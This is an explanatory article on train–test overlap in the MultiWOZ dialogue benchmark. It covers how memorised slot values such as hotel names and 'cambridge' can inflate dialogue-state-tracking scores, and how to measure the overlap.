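# Train–test overlap in benchmarks: shared slot values in MultiWOZ and inflated scores

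## What a test set is for, and how MultiWOZ is scored

Train–test overlap is content that appears in both the training data and the test data of a machine-learning model. Researchers use a model's score on a test set, a collection of cases they keep out of its training, to estimate how well it will do on new cases. If the test set repeats names, places or whole items from the training data, the model can get some answers right from memory, and the estimate comes out too high. The problem affects both small models built for one task and large language models trained on text from the web.

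MultiWOZ is a public dataset of about 10,000 written conversations in which a tourist asks a clerk about hotels, trains and restaurants in and around Cambridge, England. It is convenient for studying overlap because its training and test conversations draw on the same small database of places. Researchers have also examined it closely since its release in 2018, and they still use it. For example, Dokme and Heck (2026) ran eight language models on it in *Lost with a Map*.

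### Training, validation and test data

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the method as a simple trick in which the data is split in two, model builders do anything they like with the training part, and the models are ranked on the test part. In practice most projects also set aside a validation part. Builders try several versions of a model, with different designs or settings, and keep the one that does best on the validation data. They don't use the test set until they have chosen, because picking the version with the best test score would partly select for luck on those particular items.

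The resulting score says something fairly narrow. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write it as an average error over the n test items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. Researchers want to know R(f), the average penalty over everything the same source of data could produce. R̂ is a good estimate of R if the test data are independent of the model (which rules out training on them), the items are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough items.

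These conditions allow a test item to share a hotel name with a training item. If the source is a town with a few dozen hotels, fresh conversations will name the same hotels, and a model that has memorised them will do well on those conversations. The overlap becomes a problem when somebody reads the score as a measure of something wider, such as the ability to follow what any user says about any town. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step from a score to a wider claim as a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing, and hold that it needs its own assumptions and evidence.

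### The making of MultiWOZ

Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *MultiWOZ*, collected the conversations by the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person plays the part of the machine. One crowd worker played the tourist and another played the clerk, or wizard. (Several workers could contribute to one conversation, each reading the history before adding to it.)

A program first sampled a goal at random from the fields and values of the database and turned it into instructions for the tourist. In one sample goal, the tourist wants a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, for three people and five nights from Monday, and then a moderately priced Australasian restaurant in the same area. If no such restaurant exists, the tourist should ask for British food. The program sometimes included impossible requests like this so that tourists would change their minds as real users do.

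The clerk entered the tourist's requirements in a web form that searched the database. The form kept its contents from one turn to the next, so it also served as a running label of what the tourist wanted. This saved the cost of a separate labelling job, but it meant that the labels came from people who were busy helping the tourist.

In all, 1,249 workers produced 10,438 conversations in seven domains: attraction, hospital, hotel, police, restaurant, taxi and train. Later papers count bus as an eighth. About two thirds of the conversations (7,032) cover more than one domain. Budzianowski and colleagues split the conversations at random into 8,438 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

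The split is not entirely random, because the validation and test sets contain only conversations that completed the tourist's task. Hospital and police conversations occur only in the training set, so Wu, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used only the other five domains in *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*.

A random split of this kind puts different conversations in the training and test sets, but the same places can appear in both because every goal was drawn from one database. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, found that the test set had almost no slot values that weren't in the training set.

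### Following one conversation

Overlap matters most for dialogue state tracking, in which the system must record, after each user turn, everything the user has settled on so far. A slot is a field to fill, such as the destination of a train, and its value is what fills it, such as "cambridge". Several domains have a slot called "name" or "day", so researchers add the domain to form a domain-slot-value triplet, such as (train, destination, cambridge). The dialogue state at a given turn is the set of all triplets that apply at that point.

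One short conversation that Nekvinda and Dušek reprint runs as follows. The user asks for a train that reaches Birmingham New Street by 16:15. The clerk asks which day, and the user answers Friday, leaving from Cambridge. The clerk then offers a train that departs at 13:01 and arrives at 15:44, and the user books it for three people. Next the user wants information on Queens' College, which the clerk supplies, and finally the user says goodbye. Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021), in *MultiWOZ 2.4*, describe the usual assumption that the state should rest mainly on what the user has said. On that assumption the states are these:

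| After user turn | Dialogue state |
|---|---|
| 1 | (train, destination, birmingham new street), (train, arrive by, 16:15) |
| 2 | (train, destination, birmingham new street), (train, arrive by, 16:15), (train, day, friday), (train, departure, cambridge) |
| 3 | the four triplets of turn 2 and (train, people, 3) |
| 4 | the five triplets of turn 3 and (attraction, name, queens' college) |
| 5 | the same six triplets as at turn 4 |

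The college's phone number and entrance fee never enter the state, because the user is asking for them rather than using them to narrow a search. It is less clear whether the label should include the offered train's times, 13:01 and 15:44, once the user has accepted that train, and crowd workers disagreed about this. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) shows two conversations in which the user accepts an offered train, but the label records the arrival time in only one of them.

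This conversation is easy to track because the user states nearly every value outright. In other conversations, a tracker has to work out what "the same area as the hotel" refers to, and the area may have been given several turns earlier. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2020) marks such references in about a fifth of the conversations.

### Joint goal accuracy

The standard score is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which the whole predicted state is correct. If Bₜ is the true state at turn t and B̂ₜ the prediction, then over T turns

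joint goal accuracy = (number of turns with B̂ₜ = Bₜ) / T

Wu and colleagues count a turn as correct only if every predicted value matches exactly. Suppose a tracker outputs the right four triplets at turn 2 of the Birmingham conversation. That turn scores 1. At turn 3 it outputs five triplets but gives 15:44 for "arrive by", because it used the time the clerk offered instead of the user's deadline. The turn scores 0, even though the other four values are right. If the wrong time stays in the state until the end, turns 4 and 5 fail too, and the conversation scores two turns out of five, or 40%. A turn also fails if the tracker adds a triplet the user never asked for.

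Slot accuracy, a more lenient measure, checks each slot separately, including the many that should be empty. The five domains have 30 domain-slot pairs, so five turns make 150 decisions. This tracker got three wrong, for a slot accuracy of 98%. The two measures can rank models differently. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, their own tracker, TRADE, had a slot accuracy of 96.92% and a joint goal accuracy of 48.62%, while an earlier tracker, GCE, had 98.42% and 36.27%.

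Recent work still uses the strict measure. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) uses the same definition, and *Beyond More Context* (2025) reports joint goal accuracy as its main result because average accuracy over the filled slots is often close to its ceiling. The strictness matters for overlap because one wrong hotel name early in a conversation can make every later turn count as wrong, so whether a model has learned a fairly small number of names can change the score substantially.

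The validation and test parts together have more than 14,000 turns, but the turns of one conversation are far from independent because errors persist from turn to turn. Treating each of the 1,000 test conversations as a single observation, which is the cautious extreme, gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for a score near 50%. A one-point gap between two trackers is therefore little evidence that one is better.

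Current language models often skip the written state and go straight from the conversation to a database query. Dokme and Heck scored these queries across five models on held-out MultiWOZ conversations and found that 31.8% were exactly right. Adding a component that corrects the queries raised this to 62.1%.

### Closed and open slots

Slots differ greatly in how many values they can take. Eric, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *MultiWOZ 2.1*, counted the distinct values of each slot in the training data. After their corrections they found 5 for a restaurant's price range and 8 for the day of a train, against 89 for the name of a hotel, 190 for the name of a restaurant and 252 for the destination of a taxi. (There are only three price bands and seven days. The surplus is probably special entries such as "dontcare", which marks a user with no preference.)

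Zang and colleagues turned this difference into a rule. They call a slot categorical if it has fewer than 50 distinct values in the training data, and they list its permitted values in advance. Any other slot is non-categorical and has no list, so the tracker has to take the value from the conversation. Plainer names are "closed" for categorical slots, such as days, areas and price ranges, and "open" for non-categorical ones, such as names and times.

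The threshold classifies some slots oddly. The train destination slot has 27 values in Eric and colleagues' count, so it counts as closed, yet its values are place names, and a railway in another region would have entirely different ones. The taxi destination slot counts as open. For an audit of overlap, it makes more sense to ask whether the list of values is closed in the real world than whether it is short in the data. Any two sets of travel conversations will share the days of the week, and a tracker should know them beforehand. But restaurants open and close, and as Zang and colleagues point out, the set of possible names changes with every database update. A tracker in real use will have to handle names that were not in its training data, and a test that contains only familiar names does not measure that ability.

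### Corrected labels are a separate matter

The original release, version 2.0, had many wrong labels, and four corrected versions followed. For version 2.1, Eric and colleagues changed more than 32% of the state labels, across 40% of the turns. For version 2.2, Zang and colleagues corrected the states at a further 17.3% of user turns and introduced the division between closed and open slots. For version 2.3, Han and colleagues mainly corrected the dialogue acts, which label what an utterance does (such as requesting or recommending something), and then updated the states to match. For version 2.4, Ye and colleagues corrected only the validation and test labels and deliberately kept the noisy training labels from 2.1.

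These repairs fix wrong labels, which can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. This is a separate problem from overlap. In one case that Ye and colleagues corrected, the user asks for Portuguese food but the old label reads "Portugese", so a tracker that spelled the word correctly was marked wrong on that turn. The repairs change scores, mostly upwards in version 2.4, but the hotels and stations in the conversations stay the same, so a test set with corrected labels can overlap with the training data as much as before.

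Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, repaired inconsistent labels in roughly 70% of the conversations. They also found entity bias, a very uneven distribution of values within a slot. They left it in the training data, reasoning that bias is not strictly an error in a dataset and that better models should deal with it.

### Overlap, leakage and contamination

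Overlap is a property of the data, so anyone can find it by comparing the training and test sets, without running a model. A harmless example is the value "friday", which appears in both sets in MultiWOZ.

Leakage is overlap between training and test data that lets a model score on the test without the skill the test is meant to measure. A tracker benefits from leakage when it fills in a guesthouse's name because that name was common in training, and the answer happens to be right. Showing leakage requires evidence about how the model behaves, which a count of shared values doesn't provide.

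Contamination is the presence of test items, or close versions of them, in a language model's training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on large language models, describes it as the inadvertent inclusion of benchmark samples in the pre-training text. The survey adds that test examples with some words masked or altered can raise a score almost as much as clean data from the same domain.

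Published work does not separate leakage, overlap and contamination this clearly. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports that all 753 rows of one test dataset, on women's participation in the labour force, were present with their answers in a corpus used to train language models on tables. It uses all three terms for this within a few paragraphs. This is contamination in the narrower sense, and it is leakage to the extent that the model's score depended on having trained on those rows.

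Both problems can arise with MultiWOZ, but in different models. A small tracker trained only on the training set has seen the names of the test hotels but none of the test conversations. A language model trained on web text may have seen the test conversations, including their labels, because Budzianowski and colleagues released the dataset freely online.

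## How values seen in training raise a test score

Joint goal accuracy counts a correct value the same whether the tracker memorized it in training or inferred it from the conversation. Memorization can therefore raise the score by helping the tracker predict the most frequent value, choose from a list learned in training, complete a name it has only partly identified, or predict a value that usually accompanies one it has already found. How much each of these helps depends on how the tracker produces its answers.

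### Three ways to fill a slot

A classifying tracker has a fixed list of values for each slot. It scores each value against the conversation and outputs the highest-scoring one. Xu and Hu (2018) point out in *An End-to-end Approach for Handling Unknown Slot Values in Dialogue State Tracking* that such a tracker cannot output a value missing from its list.

Xu and Hu's own tracker instead copies values from the conversation. It picks the positions where a value starts and ends, and outputs the words in that span, such as "birmingham new street". A small added classifier handles answers that nobody says aloud, such as "dontcare". *TripPy* (Heck, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2020) introduced a copying tracker for MultiWOZ. At each turn, a component called a slot gate determines for each slot whether to fill it and where to copy the value from: the user's words, the clerk's last offer, or another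 slot that already has a value.

A generating tracker writes the whole state out as text, one word or part of a word at a time. SimpleTOD, a version of the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on MultiWOZ, works this way and can produce words that aren't in the conversation. Some trackers, such as TRADE, mix the methods. TRADE generates values, but it can take each word from either the conversation or its fixed vocabulary.

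### Guessing "cambridge"

Qian and colleagues found that "cambridge" is the destination in about half of MultiWOZ's train conversations. They counted 13 possible destinations, so an equal split would give each under 8%. (Eric and colleagues counted 27 values in version 2.1; Qian and colleagues started from version 2.2.) The skew is unsurprising in a tourist service for Cambridge, since most train passengers are presumably leaving the city or returning to it.

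A tracker that answered "cambridge" for every train booking would get about half of the destinations right without reading any of them. No real tracker is that crude, but one that reads most destinations correctly can still fall back on "cambridge" when it can't make out the rest. Let r be the share of destinations that it reads correctly, and g the chance that its fallback guess is right. Its accuracy on the slot is then

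a = r + (1 − r)g

If the tracker reads 80% of destinations correctly (r) and the guess is right in 50% of the cases where reading fails (g), accuracy is 90%. With destinations absent from training, the guess would always fail, so g would be 0 and accuracy would be 80%. The guess therefore adds 10 points, assuming that reading fails equally often for Cambridge and for other places. Memory adds more the worse a tracker reads, and nothing if it reads everything correctly. The same formula covers the other routes if g stands for the chance that memory supplies the right value when reading fails.

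Qian and colleagues give an example from a conversation about a train. Early on, the user gives the day of travel, and SimpleTOD correctly adds "wednesday" to the state. It also adds (train, destination, cambridge), although nobody has mentioned Cambridge. They suggest that the skew in the training data explains this error. The unsupported triplet makes the turn count as wrong. But if the user had referred to Cambridge indirectly and the tracker had failed to interpret the reference, the same skew could have produced the right answer, and the score would not have shown that the answer came from the training data rather than the conversation.

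Frequency is probably only part of the explanation. Soltau, Shafran and colleagues (2022), in *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)*, changed the values in the input to a generating tracker with a joint goal accuracy of 55.4%, close to the best at the time. In their examples, the tracker still returned the original values. It gave the destination as "cambridge" for "i want to go to new york" and as "ely" for "i want to go to dublin", and it gave 17:43 for a train leaving at 17:41. "Ely" is not the most common destination, so the tracker seems to have tied it to something in the surrounding text. Heck, Lubis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Dialogue State Tracking with Weak Supervision and Sparse Data*, describe this kind of over-fitting, in which a model memorises values together with their contexts. Soltau and colleagues give only a handful of examples, too few to show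 how common the behaviour is.

A classifying tracker can favour "cambridge" in the same way, since half of its training examples reward a high score for that value. A copying tracker can output the word only if it occurs in the conversation. In MultiWOZ it often does, because clerks mention the city when they describe a train or say goodbye, so a copying tracker that favours familiar words could still pick it.

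Xu and Hu saw a related problem in a copier they trained on DSTC2, an older set of restaurant conversations. Most types of food occur more than ten times in its training data, and "italian" occurs almost 500 times. The copier often memorised these frequent values and failed to learn the surrounding wording, which it would need to pick out a new value.

### Choosing from a learned list

A classifying tracker chooses each value from a list, as in a multiple-choice question. It needs only enough evidence to pick "huntingdon marriott" over the other 88 hotel names, and the word "marriott" would probably be enough. The list also supplies the exact spelling required for a correct score. In MultiWOZ, a list made from the training data almost always includes the right answer.

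The TripPy paper compares two versions of an earlier tracker on MultiWOZ 2.1. The version that chose values from lists scored 53.30%, and the version that only copied them from the conversation scored 40.39%. Overlap doesn't explain the whole 13-point gap, because a tracker that only copies also fails when the user says "upscale" and the label is "expensive", or when the user accepts an offer without repeating its name. TripPy has no list of candidate values and scored 55.29%, apparently largely because it can also copy from the clerk's offers and from other slots.

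Trackers that copy values can still benefit from having seen the test names in training, because the slot gate has to recognise that there is something to copy. In their 2022 work, Heck and colleagues ran an improved TripPy on a test set that mixes up types of name, so that a street name may stand in for a train station. The gate's performance fell by 23.3% (relative) on the train slots and by 6.4% on the others. They believe the gate failed because most of the substitutes didn't look like train stations.

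Cho, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thy Strengths*, found the same weakness with names whose letters were scrambled, such as "osdi jkal" for a restaurant. They examined cases that a copying tracker got right early in training but wrong at the end. In more than 80% of these cases, the fully trained tracker left the slot empty. With more training, it had apparently come to rely on names it had seen in training.

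Trackers that generate values have no explicit list to choose from, but fine-tuning makes them likely to output names from the training labels. Cho and colleagues found that about 5% of the names three such trackers produced on the ordinary MultiWOZ test set did not occur in the conversation. Some of these may be harmless respellings.

### Completing a half-read name

Long names give a tracker more chances to make a mistake. Wu and colleagues found that TRADE's error rates were highest on the names of restaurants (8.50%), attractions (8.17%) and hotels (7.86%), which they attributed to the large number of possible values. *MA-DST* (2020), which describes a later tracker of the same family, reports that the tracker's common errors include values that differ from the label by a single word or character. Since only an exact match counts, memorizing the full name helps a tracker a good deal.

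Memorising the labellers' habits also raises a tracker's score. In one conversation described by Qian and colleagues, the user and the clerk discuss the "huntingdon marriott hotel", but the label is "huntingdon marriott". SimpleTOD gave the longer form and failed the turn. A tracker that had learned the shorter form from the training labels would have passed. When Qian and colleagues accepted any value that was more than 90% similar to the label, scores rose by roughly one to five percentage points. A tracker based on BART, another pre-trained language model, rose from 67.4% to 72.3% on their corrected data.

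A classifying tracker turns partial names into full ones because it can only output whole entries from its list. A generating tracker can complete a partial name as it did in training. A copying tracker reproduces the text, including typing errors, so it needs a separate way to correct them. Cho and colleagues point out that TripPy comes with a table of corrections for misspellings found in the training data. The table doesn't draw on the test set directly, but it gives TripPy an advantage when the test contains similar names.

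Speech offers the clearest evidence for this route because speech recognition often garbles names. Soltau and colleagues trained a generative tracker on written MultiWOZ conversations. It scored 58.1% on written test input and 47.2% on automatic transcripts of speech. Retraining on transcripts raised the second score to 56.0%, but they call this result misleading. On a test set with unfamiliar American names, retraining on transcripts raised a similar tracker's score only from 16.5% to 18.3%.

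The likely reason is that a garbled "cambridge" is easy to correct when there are only 13 destinations to choose from. If the recogniser outputs "marcy" for Moxee, a town in Washington State, a tracker that was not trained on the name Moxee cannot correct the error. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because the second test used people's own paraphrases of the user's lines, which are also harder to follow in other ways.

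### Recalling values that go together

Each restaurant in the database has one area, one type of food and one price range, so its name determines the other three. Those three values can also identify the restaurant, since there may be only one expensive Portuguese restaurant in the centre.

*Rethinking Dialogue State Tracking with Reasoning* (2020) describes a tracker that uses the database's explicit links between venues and their attributes. Its error rate on the names of restaurants, hotels and attractions was on average 82% lower than TRADE's. Time slots, which have little to do with any particular venue, hardly improved. Using a database this way is ordinary good design, but the training labels contain many of the same links, and a tracker that memorises them gets similar help on any test about the same venues.

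Generating trackers can readily use such links because they write the state in sequence, and each value affects the next. Qian and colleagues give an example from the BART-based tracker. The user wants a moderately priced four-star guesthouse, and the clerk offers one called "hotel kings cross", a name that Qian and colleagues had substituted for the original. The tracker gets the price, the stars and the type right, but gives the name as "a and b guest house", which nobody has mentioned. That name fits the kind of place the user asked for, which suggests that the tracker produced it from the description. A classifying tracker can learn similar associations, but in a copying tracker they can affect only which words it copies and whether it copies any.

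Recall can also lower a score. *Inference is All You Need* (2024) used ChatGPT as a tracker. In one example, the user says only that the restaurant is called Eraina, but the model also records the food as European and the price range as expensive. The paper attributes these additions to knowledge from pre-training and counts them as an error because the label contains only the name.

Qian and colleagues note that some of the older labels contained values taken from the database. In one conversation they found, a hotel booking has the label "monday" although nobody mentions Monday. A tracker that only reads the conversation will fail on a turn with such a faulty label, while one that guesses or recalls the value may pass.

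### What a fine-tuned Llama 2 retains

In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (March 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured how many training values a larger generative tracker retains. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023, on MultiWOZ, had it generate dialogue states without any conversation as input, and checked whether the outputs occurred in the training data. The figures below are the best results, each for the 100 outputs ranked most likely to come from the training data.

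| What the model received | Values that occur in training | Whole states that occur in training |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation; existing ranking methods | about 67% | 26% |
| No conversation; a new ranking method | 76% | 42% |
| Part of a state from the training data | up to 100% | over 70% |

These are precision figures, so 42% means that 42 of the 100 selected states were in the training data, not that the model had retained 42% of that data. The test for a match is also generous, because an output counts if it forms part of a longer training state. With no conversation and the existing ranking methods, the matching states averaged fewer than three triplets. A model could combine common values into an output such as a train on Friday for two people and match a training state by chance.

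Some outputs are more specific. One combines an expensive restaurant with a train from Cambridge to London Kings Cross for two people, though even these are popular choices.

The results for partial states are the most direct evidence of whether the model learned which values go together. As Zhang and colleagues gave the model more of a training state, it ranked the correct next slot first more often, rising from 40% to 70% of cases. It ranked the correct value first in only 20% to 30% of cases, however much of the state it was given. So the model had learned fairly well which slot users tend to specify next, but much less about which value they choose. This makes sense, because a user's taste in restaurants doesn't determine which day they take a train.

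Retention of this kind doesn't prove that the model's test score is too high. The model may extract the value correctly from the conversation, in which case its ability to recall the value doesn't affect the score. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much of the model's tracking accuracy came from memory, so their study suggests that g in the formula is above zero for this model but doesn't determine r.

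### When overlap is fair

Overlap between training and test values arguably doesn't matter for some systems. Suppose a company runs a booking service only for Cambridge. Its users will ask for the same hotels that appear in the training data, so a test without those hotels would measure a skill the company doesn't need. If half of its train passengers are going to Cambridge, a tracker that favours "cambridge" when the phone line is bad will be right more often than one with no preference. Qian and colleagues partly agree, writing that the skew reflects some real-world facts and usually helps a model to learn from limited data.

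The point about demand is weaker than it looks for MultiWOZ, because a program drew the tourists' goals from the database. The frequencies therefore probably reflect the database's contents and the sampling more than what tourists want. Even real demand for Cambridge wouldn't justify SimpleTOD filling in "cambridge" unprompted. A system that hasn't been told the destination should ask for it, but if the state already contains one, the system has no reason to ask, and about half of the passengers will be offered the wrong train.

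The point about the shared database holds as long as the database stays the same. Xu and Hu, who had built dialogue systems in industry, report that they often could not get a complete list of values because the database belonged to a partner company and their system could only query it. Where lists existed, they could be very large and change constantly. Balaraman and Magnini (2019) explain in *A Robust Data-Driven Approach for Dialogue State Tracking of Unseen Slot Values* that extending the list generally means retraining a classifying tracker.

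Xu and Hu also distinguish unseen values, which are missing from the training data, from unknown values, which are missing from every list the system has. A hotel that opened last week may be unseen but known if its owner has entered it in the database. The 2022 tracker from Heck and colleagues can use such an entry. It compares the conversation with candidate values stored outside the model, so it doesn't have to memorise them, and an operator can update them while the system is running. A song in a partner's private catalogue is unknown, so the tracker has to take its title from the user's words.

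MultiWOZ tests neither situation. Nekvinda and Dušek observe that a system could in theory memorise the entire database and stop consulting it, which they call "a rather unrealistic assumption".

A high score on the existing test set therefore supports different claims depending on where the tracker will work:

| Where the tracker will work | What a high score supports | What else one would need to know |
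|---|---|---|
| Same city, unchanged database | It will do about as well on similar conversations, whether by reading or from memory | Whether real users ask for the same things, in the same proportions, as the test conversations |
| Same city, with new venues and an up-to-date list | It can handle the older venues | How it does on new names that are on the list |
| Any service without a full list | It can handle values that were in its training data | How it does on names that occur only in the conversation |
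| Another city | It may handle days, party sizes and price ranges, if its scores on those slots are high when taken separately | How it does on that city's hotels, restaurants and stations |

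## Counting what training and test data share

Counting the overlap between training and test data takes six steps: choosing the unit to compare, standardizing spellings, deciding whether a repeated value counts once or every time it occurs, choosing what to divide by, computing the figure, and reading through the items that didn't match. The result depends heavily on these choices, so the published figures for overlap in MultiWOZ, which range from 17% to 100%, may all be correct.

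### Choosing the unit

The smallest useful unit to count is a bare value, such as "cambridge". Adding the slot gives a pair, (destination, cambridge), and adding the domain gives a triplet, (train, destination, cambridge). An auditor can also compare complete dialogue states, whole conversations, or the goals that the tourists received.

Larger units match less often because more parts have to be the same. A test value can appear in the training data even when its full triplet of domain, slot and value does not. *CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) lists the test values that never occur in training under the same domain and slot, including "cambridge" as the name of an attraction. The word appears thousands of times in the MultiWOZ training data, but never in that slot.

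The best unit for counting overlap depends on what the model could have memorised. Triplets best suit a classifying tracker with a separate list of values for each slot, because learning a hotel's name doesn't help it fill the taxi destination slot if the name is missing from that slot's list. A copying tracker may recognise a familiar name in any slot, so the bare value is the better unit for it.

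Most projects check only that the training and test data share no conversations. Dokme and Heck, for example, separated the data this way in their 2026 measurements of language models on MultiWOZ. This check does not count the names that appear in both sets.

### Spelling and aliases

Nekvinda and Dušek give two examples of values with more than one correct form. "4pm" is the same time as "16:00", and "the botanical gardens at cambridge university" is the same place as "cambridge university botanic gardens". A program that compares strings treats each form as a separate value, so it underestimates the overlap.

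The number of distinct values shows how much cleaning a dataset needs. In *HyST*, Goel, Paul and Hakkani-Tür (2019) found 19 distinct values for restaurant area and 24 for hotel area in the training data of the original release, although the town has only five areas (centre, north, south, east and west). They also found 29 train destinations, whereas Qian and colleagues counted 13.

Simple rules remove much of this variation. An auditor can put everything in lower case, convert times to one format and drop a leading "the". Linking every name to its database entry and comparing the entries is more thorough.

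Leaman, Islamaj and Lu (2026), in *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?*, show how far the results can differ. They examined nine collections of biomedical text in which people had marked the names of things such as diseases, chemicals and cell types. In CellLink, a collection about cell types, the two parts they compared shared 9.1% of their exact names but 40.6% of the underlying concepts. Biologists build new names for cell populations from familiar words, so the same cell type can appear under a new name.

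Merging can also go too far. A rule that drops words like "lodge" and "restaurant" would turn "cambridge lodge" into "cambridge". For some questions, the original strings are the right ones to compare. If the label is "the gonville hotel" and a classifying tracker's list contains only "gonville hotel", the tracker cannot output the string that would be marked correct, even though the hotel is on its list. It makes sense to report counts of both strings and places.

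### Distinct values, mentions and denominators

Suppose a test set has 100 turns, and in 20 of them the user names a train destination. Eighteen of the 20 are to Cambridge, one is to Ely and one is to Norwich. The training data contain four destinations: Cambridge, Leicester, Peterborough and Stevenage. Here are four reasonable ways to describe the overlap:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
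| Distinct-value coverage | 1 of the 3 test values occurs in training | 33% |
| Mention coverage | 18 of the 20 test mentions have a value that occurs in training | 90% |
| Jaccard overlap | 1 shared value out of 6 distinct values in either part | 17% |
| Unseen rate over all turns | 2 of 100 turns have a value missing from training | 2% |

In symbols, let V_train and V_test be the sets of distinct values, and n(v) the number of times v occurs in the test data. Then

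distinct-value coverage = |V_train ∩ V_test| / |V_test|

mention coverage = (Σ n(v) over values in both sets) / (Σ n(v) over all test values)

Jaccard overlap = |V_train ∩ V_test| / |V_train ∪ V_test|

Mention coverage is the most useful of these for judging a score, because a score is an average over turns and common values appear in more of them. In the example, a tracker that recognized only "cambridge" could get 90% of the destinations right. Distinct-value coverage better reflects the variety of the new material. It would still be 33% if the test set had 200 mentions of Ely and Norwich, even though that test set would be a much better test of new names.

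Jaccard overlap, which Leaman and colleagues use, treats the training and test sets alike. This suits a comparison between datasets but can mislead an auditor who wants to know how much of the test set is new. MultiWOZ has more than eight times as many training conversations as test conversations, so the training set probably contains some names that the test set lacks. Each of those names lowers the Jaccard figure, even if every name in the test set also appears in the training set.

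In conversations, an auditor also has to decide what counts as a mention. The user who wants a train to Birmingham New Street names the station once, but the triplet stays in the dialogue state for all five turns. Counting state entries gives extra weight to values that users mention early. This matches how joint goal accuracy works, but it makes the data look richer than they are. Counting each triplet once per conversation avoids the extra weight. Training data contain the same repetition, which Zhang and colleagues identify as one reason language models fine-tuned on such data memorise states.

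### How much of MultiWOZ's test set is familiar

Li and colleagues compared the training and test values of seven slots in MultiWOZ 2.1. The training data covered 95.6% to 99.5% of the test values, depending on the slot. The table gives the figures for five slots, with examples of unseen values. Coverage was 99.4% for train departure and destination.

| Slot | Test coverage | Some of the values listed as unseen |
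|---|---|---|
| Taxi departure | 95.6% | "aylesbray lodge", "caffee uno" |
| Attraction name | 96.2% | "street", "fitzwilliam", "cafe jello museum" |
| Restaurant name | 96.8% | "charlie", "loch", "pizza hut in cherry" |
| Hotel name | 98.4% | "flinches bed and breakfast", "wankworth house", "the gonville hotel" |
| Taxi destination | 99.5% | "ashley", "oak bistro" |

Li and colleagues describe these figures as percentages of "domain-slot values", which could mean either distinct values or mentions, but they must count mentions, or something close to them. The list of unseen values has 12 restaurant names. If those were 3.2% of the distinct names in the test set, the test set would have 375 different restaurants, but Eric and colleagues found only 190 in the much larger training set of the same version. Similarly, if the six unseen hotel names were 1.6% of the distinct names, the test set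 would have 375 hotels, compared with 89 in training.

All three unseen types of food in the list are misspellings ("europeon", "brazliian" and "weish"). Many of the unseen names are also misspelt, while others are fragments ("charlie" and "loch" look like the beginnings of longer names) or have an extra "the". None of the six hotels seems to be missing from the training conversations. The share of test mentions that refer to a new place is therefore probably well below the 0.5% to 4.4% in the table.

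Many of the unseen values that aren't mistakes are times of day. The list contains 54 strings for train departure times but only 50 different times, because four appear both with and without a leading zero, such as "9:17" and "09:17". Some of these times may also occur in the training data in another format. An unseen time is a weaker test than an unseen restaurant. Heck and colleagues point out in their paper on TripPy that times mostly follow a strict format, which makes a new one easier to spot.

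#### A count over all turns

Goel and colleagues counted unseen values in the validation set of version 2.0, and at first sight their rates are far lower. Only 0.26% of restaurant names were new. But the slot rates in their table add up to 2.87%, and they report that 2.48% of all turns had a state that a tracker limited to training values could not produce. The slot rates must therefore be shares of all turns, including turns at which the slot is empty. (If they were shares of the filled turns alone, they could account for no more than about 0.35% of turns.)

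The restaurant name is empty at 87.14% of turns. Dividing 0.26% by the remaining 12.86% gives an unseen rate of 2.0% among turns that have a restaurant name. Li and colleagues report 2.7% for the validation set of version 2.1. The two rates for hotel names differ more, at 1.6% and 3.6%, perhaps because the labels changed between the versions.

Goel and colleagues note that the 2.48% limits a tracker with a fixed list of values to about 97.5% joint goal accuracy. A tracker that could never output a new value would lose at most two and a half points on this data, so the ordinary score barely measures whether a tracker can do so.

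#### Triplets and goals

Nekvinda and Dušek found no unseen slot-value pairs in the test set and only 12 new triplets. Heck and colleagues counted over 1,000 distinct slot-value pairs in a modified version of the test set, so 12 is probably around 1%. *Context-Sensitive Generation Network for Handing Unknown Slot Values in Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) also reports no unknown values in the validation and test parts of its own modified version of MultiWOZ 2.1.

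Tidier labels could explain most of the apparent contradiction between these results and the list from Li and colleagues. A misspelled value such as "wankworth house" no longer counts as new once someone corrects it. The unit of counting explains some of the difference as well. A pair leaves out the domain, so a station that users name as a taxi destination only in the test set counts as familiar if it is a train destination in training, even though it would be a new triplet.

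Nekvinda and Dušek also compared whole goals and found 174 of the 1,000 test goals (17.4%) in the training or validation data, a far smaller share than for single values. Repeated goals should be uncommon, since seven days, eight party sizes and 13 destinations alone allow 728 combinations, and many goals cover several domains. Short goals presumably account for most of the 174 repeats.

When a goal repeats, a tracker may have trained on another conversation that ends in nearly the same dialogue state. The wording can still differ, since different crowd workers wrote the conversations. Because the comparison includes the validation data, the number of goals shared with the training set alone could be somewhat lower.

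#### The 78% figure

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *An Interpretable Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Framework for Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation*, report an entity overlap of 78% for MultiWOZ 2.1. They divide the number of shared entities by "total entities", which may count entities from both the training and test sets. In that case, a training set with 100 entities and a test set with 78 of the same ones would give 78% even though the test set has no new entities, so the figure doesn't establish that 22% of the test entities are new.

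If the total covers only the test set, 22% of the test entities are missing from training. This is possible because Yang and colleagues used a small selection of the data (1,839 training and 141 test conversations about restaurants, attractions and hotels), and fewer training conversations cover fewer names. Their system also writes the clerk's replies, so the entities they counted probably come from those replies rather than from the dialogue state.

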